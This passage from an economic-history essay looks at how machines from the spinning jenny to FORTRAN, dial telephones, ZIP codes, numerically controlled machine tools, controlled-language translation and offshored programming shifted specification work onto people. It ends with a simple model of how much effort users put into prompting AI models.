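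Preparation was a large part of the work even in England. *Spinning their Wheels* (Allen, 2018) uses costs for 1760 from an early history of the cotton trade, which put spinning a pound of ordinary weft at 9 pence and cleaning and carding at another 9 pence. A jenny that tripled the spinner's output would cut the cost of spinning to 3 pence, but the total labour cost of the yarn would fall by only a third, from 18 pence to 12, excluding the cost of the machine.

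The costs of the work around the machine also affect the comparison with France. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese objected that Allen's spinner uses her jenny to work less, when she would more realistically work the same hours and sell more yarn. They found that a jenny would then have been profitable in both countries, but they argue that it paid only where sales could grow enough to cover its upfront cost, which for some time was true only of England. Allen accepted the assumption of unchanged hours and recalculated, this time including related work such as carding and reeling, and again found that the jenny paid in England but not in France.

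### How much did spinners earn?

A bigger dispute is whether English spinners were expensive at all. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected over 2,500 records of spinners' earnings from the late sixteenth to the early nineteenth century. Writers of the time claimed that a "sturdy woman" could spin a pound of yarn a day, but most spinners in the records produced less than half that. They barely earned enough to support themselves, and their pay didn't rise much in the mid-eighteenth century. Humphries and Schneider conclude that high wages can't explain why spinning was mechanized.

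Allen replied that the records rarely show how many hours a woman worked. Many of the records came from spinning schools, whose pupils were still learning, or from charities, whose workers were poor partly because they produced little. His model already assumed that a typical spinner worked 40 per cent of full time, which implies earnings close to those his critics found for the years after 1730. He also gave new evidence, from the 1760 costs and an 1899 US government study of hand production, that a pound of cotton took a little over one full day to spin.

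Humphries and Schneider answered in *Losing the Thread* with more than 1,500 further observations. They think many spinners worked full days whenever there was fibre to spin. Even if spinners did not, they point out, merchants paid by the pound and had no reason to care how long a pound took. Neither daily wages nor rates per pound rose in a way that would explain when the machines appeared. They also note that Allen had earlier reported a peak of 12 pence a day around the time of the inventions, and had since dropped that claim.

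Much of the argument about hours doesn't affect Allen's 38 per cent return, because his formula multiplies a full day's pay by the share of the day worked. A woman who spins 40 per cent of the time at a full-day rate of 6¼ pence earns the same as one who spins all day for 2½ pence, about 52 shillings a year. If spinners earned only half as much a year as Allen assumes, the return would fall to about 8 per cent and the jenny would no longer be worth buying.

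The comparison also needs reliable figures for French earnings, and Allen takes his from the travel writer Arthur Young. Humphries and Schneider want to see records of payments to French spinners before they accept the comparison, which seems reasonable. Their evidence most weakens Allen's explanation of why someone invented the jenny in the 1760s, since steady wages can't explain the timing. It does less to weaken the simpler claim that English women bought jennies because the machines were cheap compared with the value of their time.

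### A tomato for the machine

A person picking tomatoes can go over a field several times, take only the ripe ones, and avoid squashing them. The mechanical harvester that engineers at the University of California developed could do none of this. It cut the whole plant off at the ground and shook the fruit loose, so it could harvest each plant only once.

No machine of that period could be taught to recognise a ripe tomato. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the university, had instead begun in the 1940s to breed a tomato that suited a machine. The fruit had to ripen at nearly the same time, come off the stem easily and survive the fall. Growers also had to plant more evenly and prepare smoother beds. The harvest was still only partly automated, because people rode on the harvester to pick out green fruit and lumps of earth.

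The breeding meant nobody had to specify which tomatoes to pick, because almost all of them were ready. Once Hanna had the right plant, any farm could get the solution by buying its seed.

Machine-picked tomatoes were adequate for ketchup and paste, where appearance doesn't matter. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, note that the machines were unsuitable for the delicate tomatoes sold fresh. They also report that harvesters had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled output per worker, but few growers used them at first.

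The supply of pickers changed in the 1960s. Under the Bracero programme, nearly half a million Mexican workers a year had come to US farms on seasonal contracts. From 1962 the government raised the wage farmers had to pay them, and it ended the programme on 31 December 1964. Machines picked about 4 per cent of California's processing tomatoes in 1964 and almost all of them by the end of the decade. Clemens and colleagues found no such jump in Ohio, which the end of the programme did not affect.

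The government had meant to raise the pay of American farm workers. To test whether it did, Clemens and colleagues compared states by how heavily they had relied on braceros. The researchers' model predicts that wages in a typical high-bracero state would have risen by about 12 per cent if farmers had changed nothing, and by 3 per cent if farmers could adjust only the amount of equipment they used, without changing methods or crops. The data are inconsistent with both predictions. After 1964, wages rose about as fast in states that had lost many braceros as in those that had lost few, and faster in states that had never had any.

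A shortage of labour can push farmers into buying machines without raising wages. Suppose picking by hand and picking by machine cost the same when pickers earn $1.50 an hour. If workers leave and the wage starts to rise above $1.50, some farmers buy harvesters and need fewer pickers, which brings the wage back down. Harvesters become common, but someone looking only at wages would see no lasting change, because the farmers' purchases prevented the increase they were responding to.

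The wage evidence covers many states and years and is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Clemens and colleagues call their support for the role of machines suggestive, and for tomatoes it consists mainly of the contrast between California and Ohio. They also checked whether farmers had stopped defending the programme once they had machines, and found that members of Congress from the states that used braceros most supported it to the end.

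Growers didn't pay for all of the redesign, because taxpayers covered much of the twenty years of plant breeding. A grower deciding whether to buy a harvester could ignore that cost. Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* recounts that opponents sued the University of California in 1979 for spending public money on a harvester that, they said, put people out of work and benefited only large producers.

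### Callers become operators

Almon Strowger invented a machine in 1889 that connected telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which dominated the US telephone business, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied why replacing operators took so long.

AT&T's work of connecting calls grew faster than its number of customers. A network of 1,000 telephones has about half a million possible connections, and one of 45,000 has over a billion. Operators in big cities had to learn more exchange names and reach more of the switchboard, and they made more mistakes. By the 1920s, operators made up over half the workforce of AT&T, the largest employer in the country. One writer warned in 1930 that AT&T would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

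Wages were also rising, according to AT&T's own records, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that the company mechanised sooner where labour was scarcer. The machine appealed to AT&T mainly because it limited how fast costs grew.

In AT&T's trials in the 1900s, automatic switching equipment brought no real savings and no better service, and it took about another decade to match operators for speed and accuracy. In 1917 the company began to recommend it for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 per cent fewer operators. Even then the equipment could only connect calls, while an operator could also help a caller who didn't know how to reach someone, time the conversation and write out the bill.

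So AT&T had to rearrange most of its business around the switch. Exchanges needed new equipment and sometimes new buildings, and customers needed new telephones, numbers and directories. The company also had to find other ways to handle billing, emergencies and enquiries.

One of the most important changes was a small addition to the telephone dial. City callers had always asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, but the dial had only ten holes. AT&T put letters next to the numbers, so a caller who wanted Chelsea 4152 could dial C, H, E and then the digits. Callers could keep using the names they knew while the machine received only numbers.

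Callers then had to dial numbers themselves. AT&T taught them how through newspapers, radio, film previews and in-person demonstrations. Some callers were annoyed at having to do the company's work, and some businesses may have hired secretaries to dial for them.

Feigenbaum and Gross report that at busy times the operator who answered a call handled 200 to 300 an hour, and the one who completed the connection handled 800 to 1,000, which works out to roughly 16 to 22 seconds of their combined time per call. The caller spent that time speaking to the operator and waiting. Seven turns of a rotary dial take perhaps ten seconds, so dialling may have added little to the time a call took. But it did give the caller more responsibility, since a call to the wrong house was now usually the caller's fault.

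Looking up numbers changed less abruptly. City callers already had to give operators a number, although operators would find one for anyone who asked. With a dial, callers who didn't know the number had to look it up or call for help first.

Dial telephones made up 32 per cent of AT&T's total by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, but converting the rest took nearly forty more years. Feigenbaum and Gross think this delay was mostly economic, because small rural exchanges had few possible connections and gained little from automatic switching. AT&T's experience may not apply to other firms, because it was a regulated monopoly and few callers who hated dialling could switch to another company.

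In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross traced telephone operators through census records and found that, ten years after their city switched to dial service, they were more likely to be in lower-paid work or not working at all. Overall employment didn't fall among younger women who would once have become operators, because clerical and service jobs grew, including some new kinds of work.

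### A price for four digits

Callers got no discount for dialling. In the post, some customers did eventually get paid for their trouble.

A clerk who sorted American mail by hand had to memorise which post offices belonged to which route. This was local knowledge, like the translator's knowledge of the spray lance, but the clerk had to learn thousands of such details. Mail volume more than doubled between 1940 and 1963, by which time about 80 per cent of it was business mail. In July 1963 the Post Office Department introduced the ZIP code, five digits that identify the region, the sorting centre and the local delivery area. Senders who wrote the code on their mail supplied the routing information that clerks had previously needed to memorise.

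The code also made machines more useful. A clerk at the keyboard of a 1960s sorting machine read about one letter a second and typed a code that sent it to the right bin. From 1965 the department had optical readers too, but they could read only typed or printed addresses, not the neat handwriting that anyone at a sorting office could read.

The department asked the public to use ZIP codes and promoted them with a cartoon postman called Mr ZIP. From 1967, it required publishers and bulk advertisers to use the codes. These firms had to add a code to every address on their lists, which was a big job, but they only had to do it once for each address.

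In 1976 the department's successor, the US Postal Service, began to charge less for first-class letters that businesses had already sorted by ZIP code. In 1983 it added four optional digits, which narrow the address down to something like one side of a street or a single large building, and gave bulk senders a discount for using them. These were the prices for a standard letter from 1985 to 1988:

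| What the sender did | Price per letter | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 22¢ | none |
| Added the four digits | 21.1¢ | 0.9¢ |
| Sorted the letters | 18¢ | 4¢ |
| Sorted the letters and added the four digits | 17.5¢ | 4.5¢ |

Adding digits to make an address more exact is specification, while sorting the letters is doing part of the Postal Service's job. The Postal Service paid senders more than four times as much for sorting as for the extra digits. It also paid less for the digits if the sender had already sorted the letters, because the digits then saved it less work.

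An electricity company that posted 100,000 bills a month would save $48,000 a year by sorting them and another $6,000 by adding the four digits. If it kept its addresses on a computer, it could print the bills in ZIP code order, and nobody would have to sort them. Smaller firms could use a presort bureau, which combined and sorted mail from many offices and kept part of the discount. By the end of the 1980s, the Postal Service also gave discounts to senders who printed a machine-readable barcode on the envelope. By the early 2020s, well over half of American first-class mail was presorted.

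These discounts come closer than anything in the other episodes to a market price for specification effort. They reflect roughly what the work was worth to the Postal Service. The work must usually have cost senders less than that, or they wouldn't have done it. Only bulk mailers got the discounts, so someone who looked up the ZIP code for a birthday card paid the same postage as someone who left it off.

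### Who did the extra work?

The table separates the work people did once from the work they had to repeat.

| Machine | Done once | Repeated each time | Who did the repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | Little in Lancashire, where the methods already existed | Carding cotton and making rovings | Paid workers |
| Tomato harvester | Breeding the plant | Sorting the picked fruit | Paid workers |
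| Dial telephone | New numbers, directories and dials | Dialling | Callers, unpaid |
| Postal sorting | Designing the codes and updating address lists | Writing the code, sorting letters | The public, unpaid, and bulk mailers, for a discount |

The cost of breeding a new tomato is spread over more uses as the machine is adopted, like the cost of a glossary shared across many tasks, but dialling takes the same time for every call. The claim that cheap machines lead people to spend more time specifying therefore depends a lot on whether the machine needs work done once or at every use. The telephone and the ZIP code fit the claim well, but the harvester doesn't, because the breeders' work meant that nobody had to specify anything in the field.

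As with self-checkout, the company doesn't count its customers' time when it calculates its savings. Suppose a call costs a telephone company 4 cents with an operator and 1 cent with a machine, but dialling takes ten extra seconds of the caller's time. The company saves 3 cents. If the caller's time is worth $3.60 an hour, those seconds are worth 1 cent, so the company and the caller together are 2 cents better off. At $18 an hour, the seconds are worth 5 cents, and together they lose 2 cents on every call. The company would install the machine in both cases, unless callers could leave or demanded a lower price.

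Moving work to somebody else can also reduce the total work. The electricity company could sort its bills for almost nothing, while the Postal Service had to handle each envelope. Similarly, Feigenbaum and Gross mention that barcode scanners required shops to buy equipment and suppliers to change their packaging and labels. A biscuit manufacturer can add a barcode to a packet's design once, and it then appears on millions of packets. Labelling them in every shop would take far longer. The pressure washer firm might likewise ask its German dealer to maintain the glossary, since the dealer knows what the lance is called. This would reduce the firm's specification effort and might reduce the total too.

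### Machines that nobody remembers

All four of these machines succeeded, so they are a biased sample. Historians write about the jenny because people used it, and these cases can't show that someone will always find a way to make a task fit a cheap machine.

Allen mentions several machines that didn't catch on. John Wyatt and Lewis Paul are said to have spent £50,000 to £60,000 on a machine that spun cotton with rollers, about a hundred times Allen's estimate of what the jenny cost to develop, and it failed commercially in the 1740s. China had a machine for spinning hemp in the thirteenth century and later stopped using it. The French state paid for an automatic loom and a steam tractor in the eighteenth century, but neither was cheap enough for commercial use. Many other failed machines must have left no record.

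The Bracero study offers a fairer sample because Clemens and colleagues chose crops by how much they had relied on Mexican workers, not by whether a machine had succeeded. Of the nine crops they followed, tomatoes and cotton had a machine that farmers could adopt quickly, and sugar beets had one for part of the work. The other six, such as lettuce, strawberries and asparagus, had no comparable machine. Their growers had lost the same workers and had just as much reason to want a machine. Production of five of the six fell sharply and stayed down.

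## What work did programmable machines create?

Spinners prepared cotton to suit the jenny because they had no way to give it instructions. A programmable machine can do many jobs, but somebody has to describe each one. Computers, automatic machine tools and translation software created the work of describing jobs in this way in the second half of the twentieth century. Some of that work became an occupation, and some disappeared once software could do it.

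### Programmers who cost as much as the computer

Before 1954 nearly all programmers wrote in machine code or in assembly language, which uses short names instead of numbers but still needs about one line per machine instruction. The IBM programmer John Backus (1976) remembered the work as fun, largely because it was absurdly difficult to fit a problem into a tiny memory with a peculiar set of instructions.

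Programming was also expensive. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, estimated that the programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the computer. Debugging, or finding and fixing mistakes in programs, took up between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If a centre spent $50 on programmers and $50 on the computer, and debugging took up half the computer's time, then programming and debugging accounted for $75 of every $100. Cheaper computers would raise that share. This expense was a main reason Backus proposed FORTRAN to his boss in late 1953. Programmers would write in a language that looked like algebra, and another program, called a *compiler*, would translate it into machine code.

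Most programmers doubted that a compiler could do this well. Earlier systems had made programming easier but slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten. People tolerated this partly because computers then had no circuits for calculating with very large and very small numbers. The computers spent most of their time on slow routines that did the same job, so the extra delay was hardly noticeable. IBM's new computer, the 704, had the circuits and did these calculations ten times as fast, which made any such delay obvious. Backus believed customers might well reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones.

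Some rough arithmetic supports his worry. Suppose that solving a problem costs $100, half for programming and debugging and half for running the finished program. A compiler that cuts the first half to a quarter of its cost but doubles the running time brings the total to $12.50 + $100 = $112.50, so handwritten code is cheaper. If programming and debugging make up three-quarters of the original cost, the total is $18.75 + $50 = $68.75, so using the compiler is cheaper. A slow compiler would therefore have saved money on programs that people ran a few times, but not on those they ran every day.

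Backus's group at IBM expected to finish FORTRAN in about six months but took more than two years. They treated the design of the language as the easy part and put most of their effort into making the compiled programs fast. Because of that effort, FORTRAN's first users are a poor example of buyers who settle for worse work.

### What FORTRAN saved

In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) describe a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program in four hours. The compiler turned its 47 FORTRAN statements into about 1,000 machine instructions. The programmer found and fixed one mistake, and estimated that writing the same program by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging. The researchers admit that one example chosen by a system's makers is a poor measure of its value. This example was flattering, because it produced about 21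 instructions per statement, while Backus (1958) reports an average of seven in *Automatic Programming*.

The same paper has better evidence from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs for other firms and kept careful records of its costs. A working instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with assembly language, and programs were about the same length either way. Programming and debugging had usually made up half to three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem, so cutting their cost by three-quarters would lower the total by 38 to 56 per cent.

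General Motors used FORTRAN but didn't sell it, which makes its experience more convincing than a seller's. George Ryckman, in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, reports that FORTRAN cut programming effort at the company's research laboratories by a factor of five to ten. The total cost of a typical program fell by a factor of only 2.5, because it also included computer time, some of which went to compiling.

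The sceptics soon accepted FORTRAN. IBM released it in April 1957, and by the end of the year it accounted for 40 per cent of the work on General Motors' 704. Backus cites an April 1958 survey of 26 computer centres, which found that over half used FORTRAN for most of their problems. By that autumn it was producing more than half of the instructions for the 66 or so 704s then in use. Customers had already paid for the computer, and compiled programs ran about as fast as handwritten ones, so trying FORTRAN carried little risk.

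### Did people spend less time programming?

FORTRAN clearly reduced the specification effort for any given program. It's harder to say what happened to the total.

Ryckman's factor of five to ten doesn't include the time people spent deciding what to calculate and how. Suppose deciding takes two days and writing the program takes ten. If FORTRAN cuts the ten days to two, the whole job falls from twelve days to four, and deciding takes up half of the time instead of a sixth. A firm could then write three times as many programs in the same total time. If it wrote four times as many, it would spend a third more time on specification, counting both deciding and programming.

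It is unclear whether General Motors reached that point. Ryckman says the computer's workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have without FORTRAN, but this figure measures how fast the computer's work grew, not how many hours people worked. He also says programs became larger and more complex, so direct comparisons with the old ones soon became meaningless. Some programs would probably not have been written without FORTRAN. The people writing a program to prove geometry theorems, which they expected to need about 16,000 instructions, told Backus that it would have been virtually impossible in machine code.

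More people also learned to program. General Motors had 15 to 20 full-time programmers, and engineers with a problem had to wait for one of them. The company trained other staff to write FORTRAN themselves, as IBM had intended. In the original manual, Goldberg, Herrick and colleagues predicted that programming would require considerably less training.

In the decades since, programming has grown from a tiny occupation into one that employs millions of people. This growth is probably due mostly to cheaper computers, which made far more programs worth writing. FORTRAN's example shows only that total programming effort can keep rising while the effort per program falls steeply. IBM's own group didn't foresee this rise, and wrote in its preliminary report of 1954 that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging".

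FORTRAN did nearly eliminate one kind of work, the assignment of index registers. The 704 had three of these, which kept track of a program's place in a list of numbers, and programmers had spent a lot of time working out which to use when. The compiler now did this, often in ways that surprised its developers. But programmers also picked up a few small chores. If *a* × *b* appeared several times within one formula, for example, the 1954 report advised them to write *a* × *b* × *c* as (*a* × *b*) × *c*, so that the compiler would detect the repetition and calculate *a* × *b* only once.

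### Describing a part to a machine tool

A milling machine cuts metal with a spinning cutter. Traditionally, a machinist read the drawing of a part and turned handwheels to move the metal past the cutter. With *numerical control*, which the US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed from 1949, motors move the metal according to instructions on a punched tape. The person who prepares the tape is called a part programmer.

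Programming even a simple part takes some calculation. If a cutter 20 millimetres across is trimming the edges of a plate 100 millimetres long and 60 wide, its centre has to stay 10 millimetres outside the plate. With opposite corners of the plate at (0, 0) and (100, 60), the centre of the cutter moves from (−10, −10) to (110, −10), then to (110, 70), (−10, 70) and back to the start. For a curved edge, the programmer must replace the curve with a long series of short straight cuts and calculate where each one ends. The programmer also has to choose the cutter, its speed, the depth of each pass and the order of the cuts.

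In the late 1950s MIT developed a language called APT, which did for machine tools roughly what FORTRAN did for calculation. The programmer described the shape and specified which edges the cutter should follow, and a computer worked out the coordinates. APT couldn't supply what a machinist knew from experience, such as how a worn cutter sounds or how far a thin plate will bend. In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the historian David Noble argues that the Air Force and MIT thought the programming was trivial because they didn't know how much unspoken skill machinists used.

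A rival method, called *record-playback*, avoided most of this writing because nobody had to put the machinist's skill into words. The machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them.

In an invented example, a machinist takes two hours to make a part, and an automatic machine takes half an hour while somebody watches it. Writing and testing a program for the part takes 30 hours. The table compares the hours of work and leaves out the price of the machines.

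| Method | 5 parts | 200 parts |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 | 400 |
| Numerical control | 32.5 | 130 |
| Record-playback | 4 | 101.5 |

Numerical control makes sense here only for batches of more than 20, unless the firm can reuse the tape. Record-playback saves time from the second part on, and it is better than numerical control at any batch size.

But the example works only if a machinist can make the part well by hand. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, and nobody can turn several handwheels at once accurately enough to cut them. A recording also preserves every hesitation and slip. If a hole has to move by two millimetres, a part programmer can change one number, while a machinist may have to record the part again.

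### Cost or control?

In *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984), Noble uses these machines to argue that the people who hold power in society choose which technologies succeed. In his account, several ways of automating machine tools were equally promising, but managers and the military chose numerical control because it put managers and programmers in charge of production, while the other methods left skilled machinists in charge.

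General Electric is his main example. In 1946 it went through the largest strike in its history, and its managers then saw record-playback as defective because it still needed a machinist to make the recording. With numerical control, the instructions came from an office. In the late 1960s, the sociologist Earl Lundgren surveyed firms that used the technology and found that planning and control had shifted dramatically from the shop floor to the office.

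The military spent $62 million developing numerical control, according to Noble, and the resulting machines were still too expensive for small firms, so the market didn't simply pick the cheaper method. If record-playback had received the same money, engineers might have fixed some of its faults.

One reply to Noble is that numerical control had technical advantages. According to EBSCO's history of the technology, it became the standard both because it could automate general-purpose machine tools and because it gave managers more control. Noble doesn't deny that early record-playback had technical shortcomings. The Air Force's interest in curved parts is enough to explain why it paid for numerical control, whatever General Electric's managers thought about strikes.

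The second reply was a numerical control specialist's letter to The New York Review of Books. The specialist admired the detail of Noble's earlier work but said that his argument "just does not work" for machine tools, or more precisely for the tool and die trade, which supplies that industry. The specialist knew the trade well but relied on an earlier article and a review of the book, so the letter is useful testimony more than a refutation.

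Cost and control are also harder to separate than either side suggests. If machinists can stop production by going on strike, a manager will count that risk as part of what they cost. Paying more for a system that doesn't depend on them can then save the firm money. The saving in the table comes from fewer hours of work, which leaves more for everyone to share, whereas weakening the union mostly moves money from machinists to the company. Noble is more persuasive if he is claiming that firms considered the saving from a weaker union than if he is claiming that the saving in hours hardly mattered.

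Small workshops would be a better test of Noble's argument. Many of their owners were machinists themselves, with no union to fear and no Air Force contract, and they made the small batches for which recording works best. If suppliers had offered them a cheap, reliable record-playback machine and they had refused it, that would cast serious doubt on his argument.

Noble describes a later return to recording in digital form, and makers of paint-spraying robots had a skilled painter guide the robot's arm through the job once. Painters can easily show how they spray a chair evenly but find it hard to explain. For most metal parts, however, software now works out much of the cutter's path from a designer's computer drawing, so a part programmer does far less arithmetic than in 1960.

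### Restricting the English or correcting the French

Early translation software made a lot of mistakes. People could write the original text so that the software was less likely to mistranslate it, or correct the translation afterward, which is called *post-editing*.

Post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's translation, is only worthwhile if it is quicker than translating from scratch. In 1966 the ALPAC committee, which advised the US government, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American funding for machine translation research then fell sharply.

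The other approach is to use a *controlled language*, a version of English or another language with a fixed vocabulary and restricted grammar. Caterpillar, which makes heavy equipment, had Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Carnegie Group build KANT, a translation system based on a controlled language. According to *Controlled English for Knowledge-Based MT* (Mitamura and Nyberg, 1995), KANT requires writers to use approved words, keep their sentences simple, and mark up the text with labels that identify its parts.

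The pressure washer manual might include the instruction "Clean the filter with the hose disconnected". A person understands that the hose should come off first, but old translation software might have translated the sentence as an instruction to scrub the filter with a disconnected hose. A writer using controlled English would write "Disconnect the hose. Then clean the filter."

Writers often struggled to make sentences conform to Caterpillar Technical English, a controlled language, so Caterpillar gave them software that checked each sentence as they wrote. In *Controlled Language for Multilingual Document Production*, Kamprath, Adolphson and colleagues report that the language took significant resources to develop, but that it improved translations and made documents more consistent. Such restrictions seem to help. In 2002 Torrejón and Rico scored English-to-Spanish machine translations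 on a car industry measure where lower is better. The controlled text scored 0.45 and the uncontrolled text 0.72.

Whether this is worth the trouble depends mainly on the number of languages. Suppose that writing a manual in controlled English takes 20 extra hours and saves five hours of post-editing in each language. A firm that sells only in Germany loses 15 hours. With four languages it breaks even, and with ten it saves 30 hours. Caterpillar sells worldwide and publishes a huge number of manuals, so it had good reason to make its writers do the extra work. The pressure washer firm would have done better to correct the German translation.

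Controlled English also makes more work for technical writers, while the savings go to the translation budget. General Motors planned a similar system for translating its service information into French. In *The Controlled Automotive Service Language (CASL) Project*, Means and Godden (1996) expected it to greatly reduce the cost and time of translation, but they discuss organisational as well as technical challenges. A department that writes only for American mechanics has little reason to give up much of its vocabulary to make translation for readers in Quebec easier.

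Sometimes the language was already restricted. From 1977 a Canadian system called METEO translated weather bulletins into French with very little correction and without any change to how forecasters worked, because they had always written in short, repetitive phrases.

Modern AI models don't need help with the hose and the filter, so the grammar rules have lost most of their value for machine translation. The approved vocabulary is still useful. A model can guess that "lance", "wand" and "spray gun" all mean the same thing, but somebody at the firm has to decide which of them to print. (Post-editing has lasted too, often at lower pay, as translators found after generative AI arrived.)

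### Cheap programmers who didn't know the bank

Since the 1990s, companies in rich countries have sent a lot of software work to India, where programmers earn much less. Like AI, these programmers offer cheap work and general competence but don't know the buyer's business. Earlier studies found that offshoring saved 20 to 50 per cent when it worked, but about half of the projects saved nothing or cost more.

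Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs Between Software Projects Offshored to India*, tried to find out why. They studied six projects at one large German bank, three to develop software and three to maintain it. They chose projects of similar size that had started at around the same time, including some that had gone well and some that had gone badly. Their evidence was 27 interviews, most about two hours long, with people at the bank and its Indian suppliers.

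They found that the bank spent money beyond the suppliers' fees on four kinds of extra work. Its staff specified and designed the software, passed on knowledge, checked what the suppliers were doing, and coordinated the two teams. The amount depended largely on how much a supplier had to know about this particular bank.

| Project | Knowledge of the bank needed | Extra costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the current account system | High | High |
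| Develop a billing system for corporate payments | High | High |
| Maintain a payment platform | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Maintain a subsidiary's payment software | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Maintain two systems for corporate customers | Medium | Low |
| Develop a financial web portal | Low to medium | Low to medium |

The current account system was over 25 years old and contained business rules that the bank's staff no longer knew. The bank had planned for the supplier to do 60 per cent of the work, but according to one manager, the supplier did 30 per cent and the bank did the rest. On the billing system, the project manager needed three more people, at a cost of €600,000, and the bank eventually took back everything except the programming.

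Dibbern and colleagues distinguish two ways to make up for what a supplier doesn't know. The client can teach the supplier about the business so that the supplier can work out the details, or write instructions so complete that the supplier doesn't need to understand the business. The bank tried both, and in two projects this became so expensive that its staff took over some of the suppliers' design work.

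Suppliers' programmers rarely said when they hadn't understood something. On one project, the bank learned to have them explain its presentations back. On another, it added a storyboard when it saw, from the questions they asked and failed to ask, that they didn't understand what the web page was for. Staff turnover made the teaching less worthwhile. One manager described a key person who had learned a great deal and then "was gone for good", so the bank had to start again with somebody else.

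The exception in the table is the project for two corporate customer systems, which needed a fair amount of knowledge about the bank but caused little extra work. One possible explanation is that the supplier's project leader and a colleague had already worked on other projects there. Another is that this was the only one of the six projects in which the bank paid for time and materials instead of a fixed price. Contract theory predicts less trouble over changes in that case, but a single project can't show which explanation is right.

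Dibbern and colleagues found that the bank paid these extra costs because the suppliers' staff didn't know the bank, though most of them were keen and worked hard. Economists often blame such costs on suppliers who cheat or cut corners, but the study found little sign of this, apart from suppliers who put inexperienced people on a project or moved good ones elsewhere. An AI model that doesn't cut corners could still cause the same costs if its brief leaves out information it needs.

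The study has some serious weaknesses. The bank kept no record of the hours its staff spent, so the researchers rated the extra costs from what people said in interviews. All six projects were at one company, with no in-house project for comparison. The researchers attribute part of the silence about misunderstandings to Indian culture, but they acknowledge that they were German or educated in Germany, and one supplier's representative said that culture was never a problem. The programmers might also have kept quiet because they were young and working on a fixed-price contract, which could happen in any country.

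### Which instructions became a job?

Software took over the instructions that it could work out from what people had already written. For example, a formula and a list of the computer's registers are enough to work out which register to use, and the outline of a part and the width of the cutter determine most of the cutter's path. Working out these instructions can be tedious, but it doesn't require asking the buyer anything.

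People kept the parts that depended on outside facts or decisions. They still had to choose the formula, say how exact a hole must be, name the spray lance, and know how the bank bills a particular customer. This work never finishes, because businesses keep changing. Even if a supplier had learned all the bank's old rules, the bank's staff would have had new ones to explain.

Only some of this work became an occupation. Choosing terms at Caterpillar remained part of a technical writer's job. Programming became a career because there was an enormous amount of it to do and it took a long time to learn. FORTRAN made it quicker to learn, which by itself would have favoured engineers who programmed a little over full-time programmers. But it also made many more programs worth writing, and there was plenty of work for both.

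Employers' decisions also affected whether specification became a separate job. With numerical control, a part programmer in an office spent 30 hours writing the instructions for a part. A machinist using record-playback would have produced them in two hours of an ordinary day, and no new job title would have appeared. Counting programmers or "prompt engineers" is therefore a poor way to measure how much time people spend on specification. General Motors' engineers wrote FORTRAN and were still engineers. Some of the German bank's business staff worked 14- to 16-hour days to support a supplier, and nobody included that time in the cost of the project.

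## Do better AI models need less instruction?

A better AI model gives people a reason to write more detailed instructions, because it can act on details that a worse one would have ignored. People might still expect to tell each new model less than the last one, by analogy with compilers. FORTRAN programs were shorter than assembly programs because the compiler worked out the rest, and an AI model can fill in far more than a compiler can.

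### How much effort a prompt deserves

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, describe both effects with a small mathematical model. They write θ for the AI's capacity to turn a prompt into a good result, *s* for the user's skill at prompting, and *x* for the effort the user puts in. The quality of the result, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

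1 − exp(−θ × *s* × *x*)

so each further unit of effort improves the result by less. A unit of effort costs *k*, measured on the same scale as quality. The user does best, after subtracting the cost of the effort, by choosing

effort = ln(θ × *s* ÷ *k*) ÷ (θ × *s*)

which gives a result with a quality of 1 − *k* ÷ (θ × *s*). If θ × *s* is no greater than *k*, the AI isn't worth prompting at all.

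Jahani and colleagues write that the best effort rises as the AI improves, but their formula implies this only for fairly weak AI. Capacity appears in it twice. Inside the logarithm it raises effort, because each word of the prompt now achieves more. In the denominator it lowers effort, because the same result now takes fewer words. The slope of effort with respect to θ × *s* is

(1 − ln(θ × *s* ÷ *k*)) ÷ (θ × *s*)²

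which is positive only while θ × *s* is less than *e* times *k*, or about 2.7 times *k*. At that point the best quality is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent. Beyond it, people should put less effort into prompting a better model.

The table uses *k* = 0.1 and *s* = 1. The last column is for a buyer with a fixed adequacy bar, who stops as soon as quality reaches 50 per cent.

| Capacity (θ) | Best effort | Quality at best effort | Effort to reach 50% quality |
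|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 0.27 | 3.7 | 63% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 80% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 90% | 0.7 |

Most of the rise in effort happens at capacities below those in the table. The best amount of effort is zero at a capacity of 0.1 and 3.5 at 0.2. People start making an effort when a model becomes worth using, and after that the amount changes fairly slowly.

Once the model is worth using, a buyer with a fixed standard puts in less effort as capacity grows, and half as much each time capacity doubles. People therefore put more effort into a better model only if they want better results from it. The 63 per cent figure depends on a curve that Jahani and colleagues chose for simplicity, so the turning point in practice will probably differ.

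### Copying a picture

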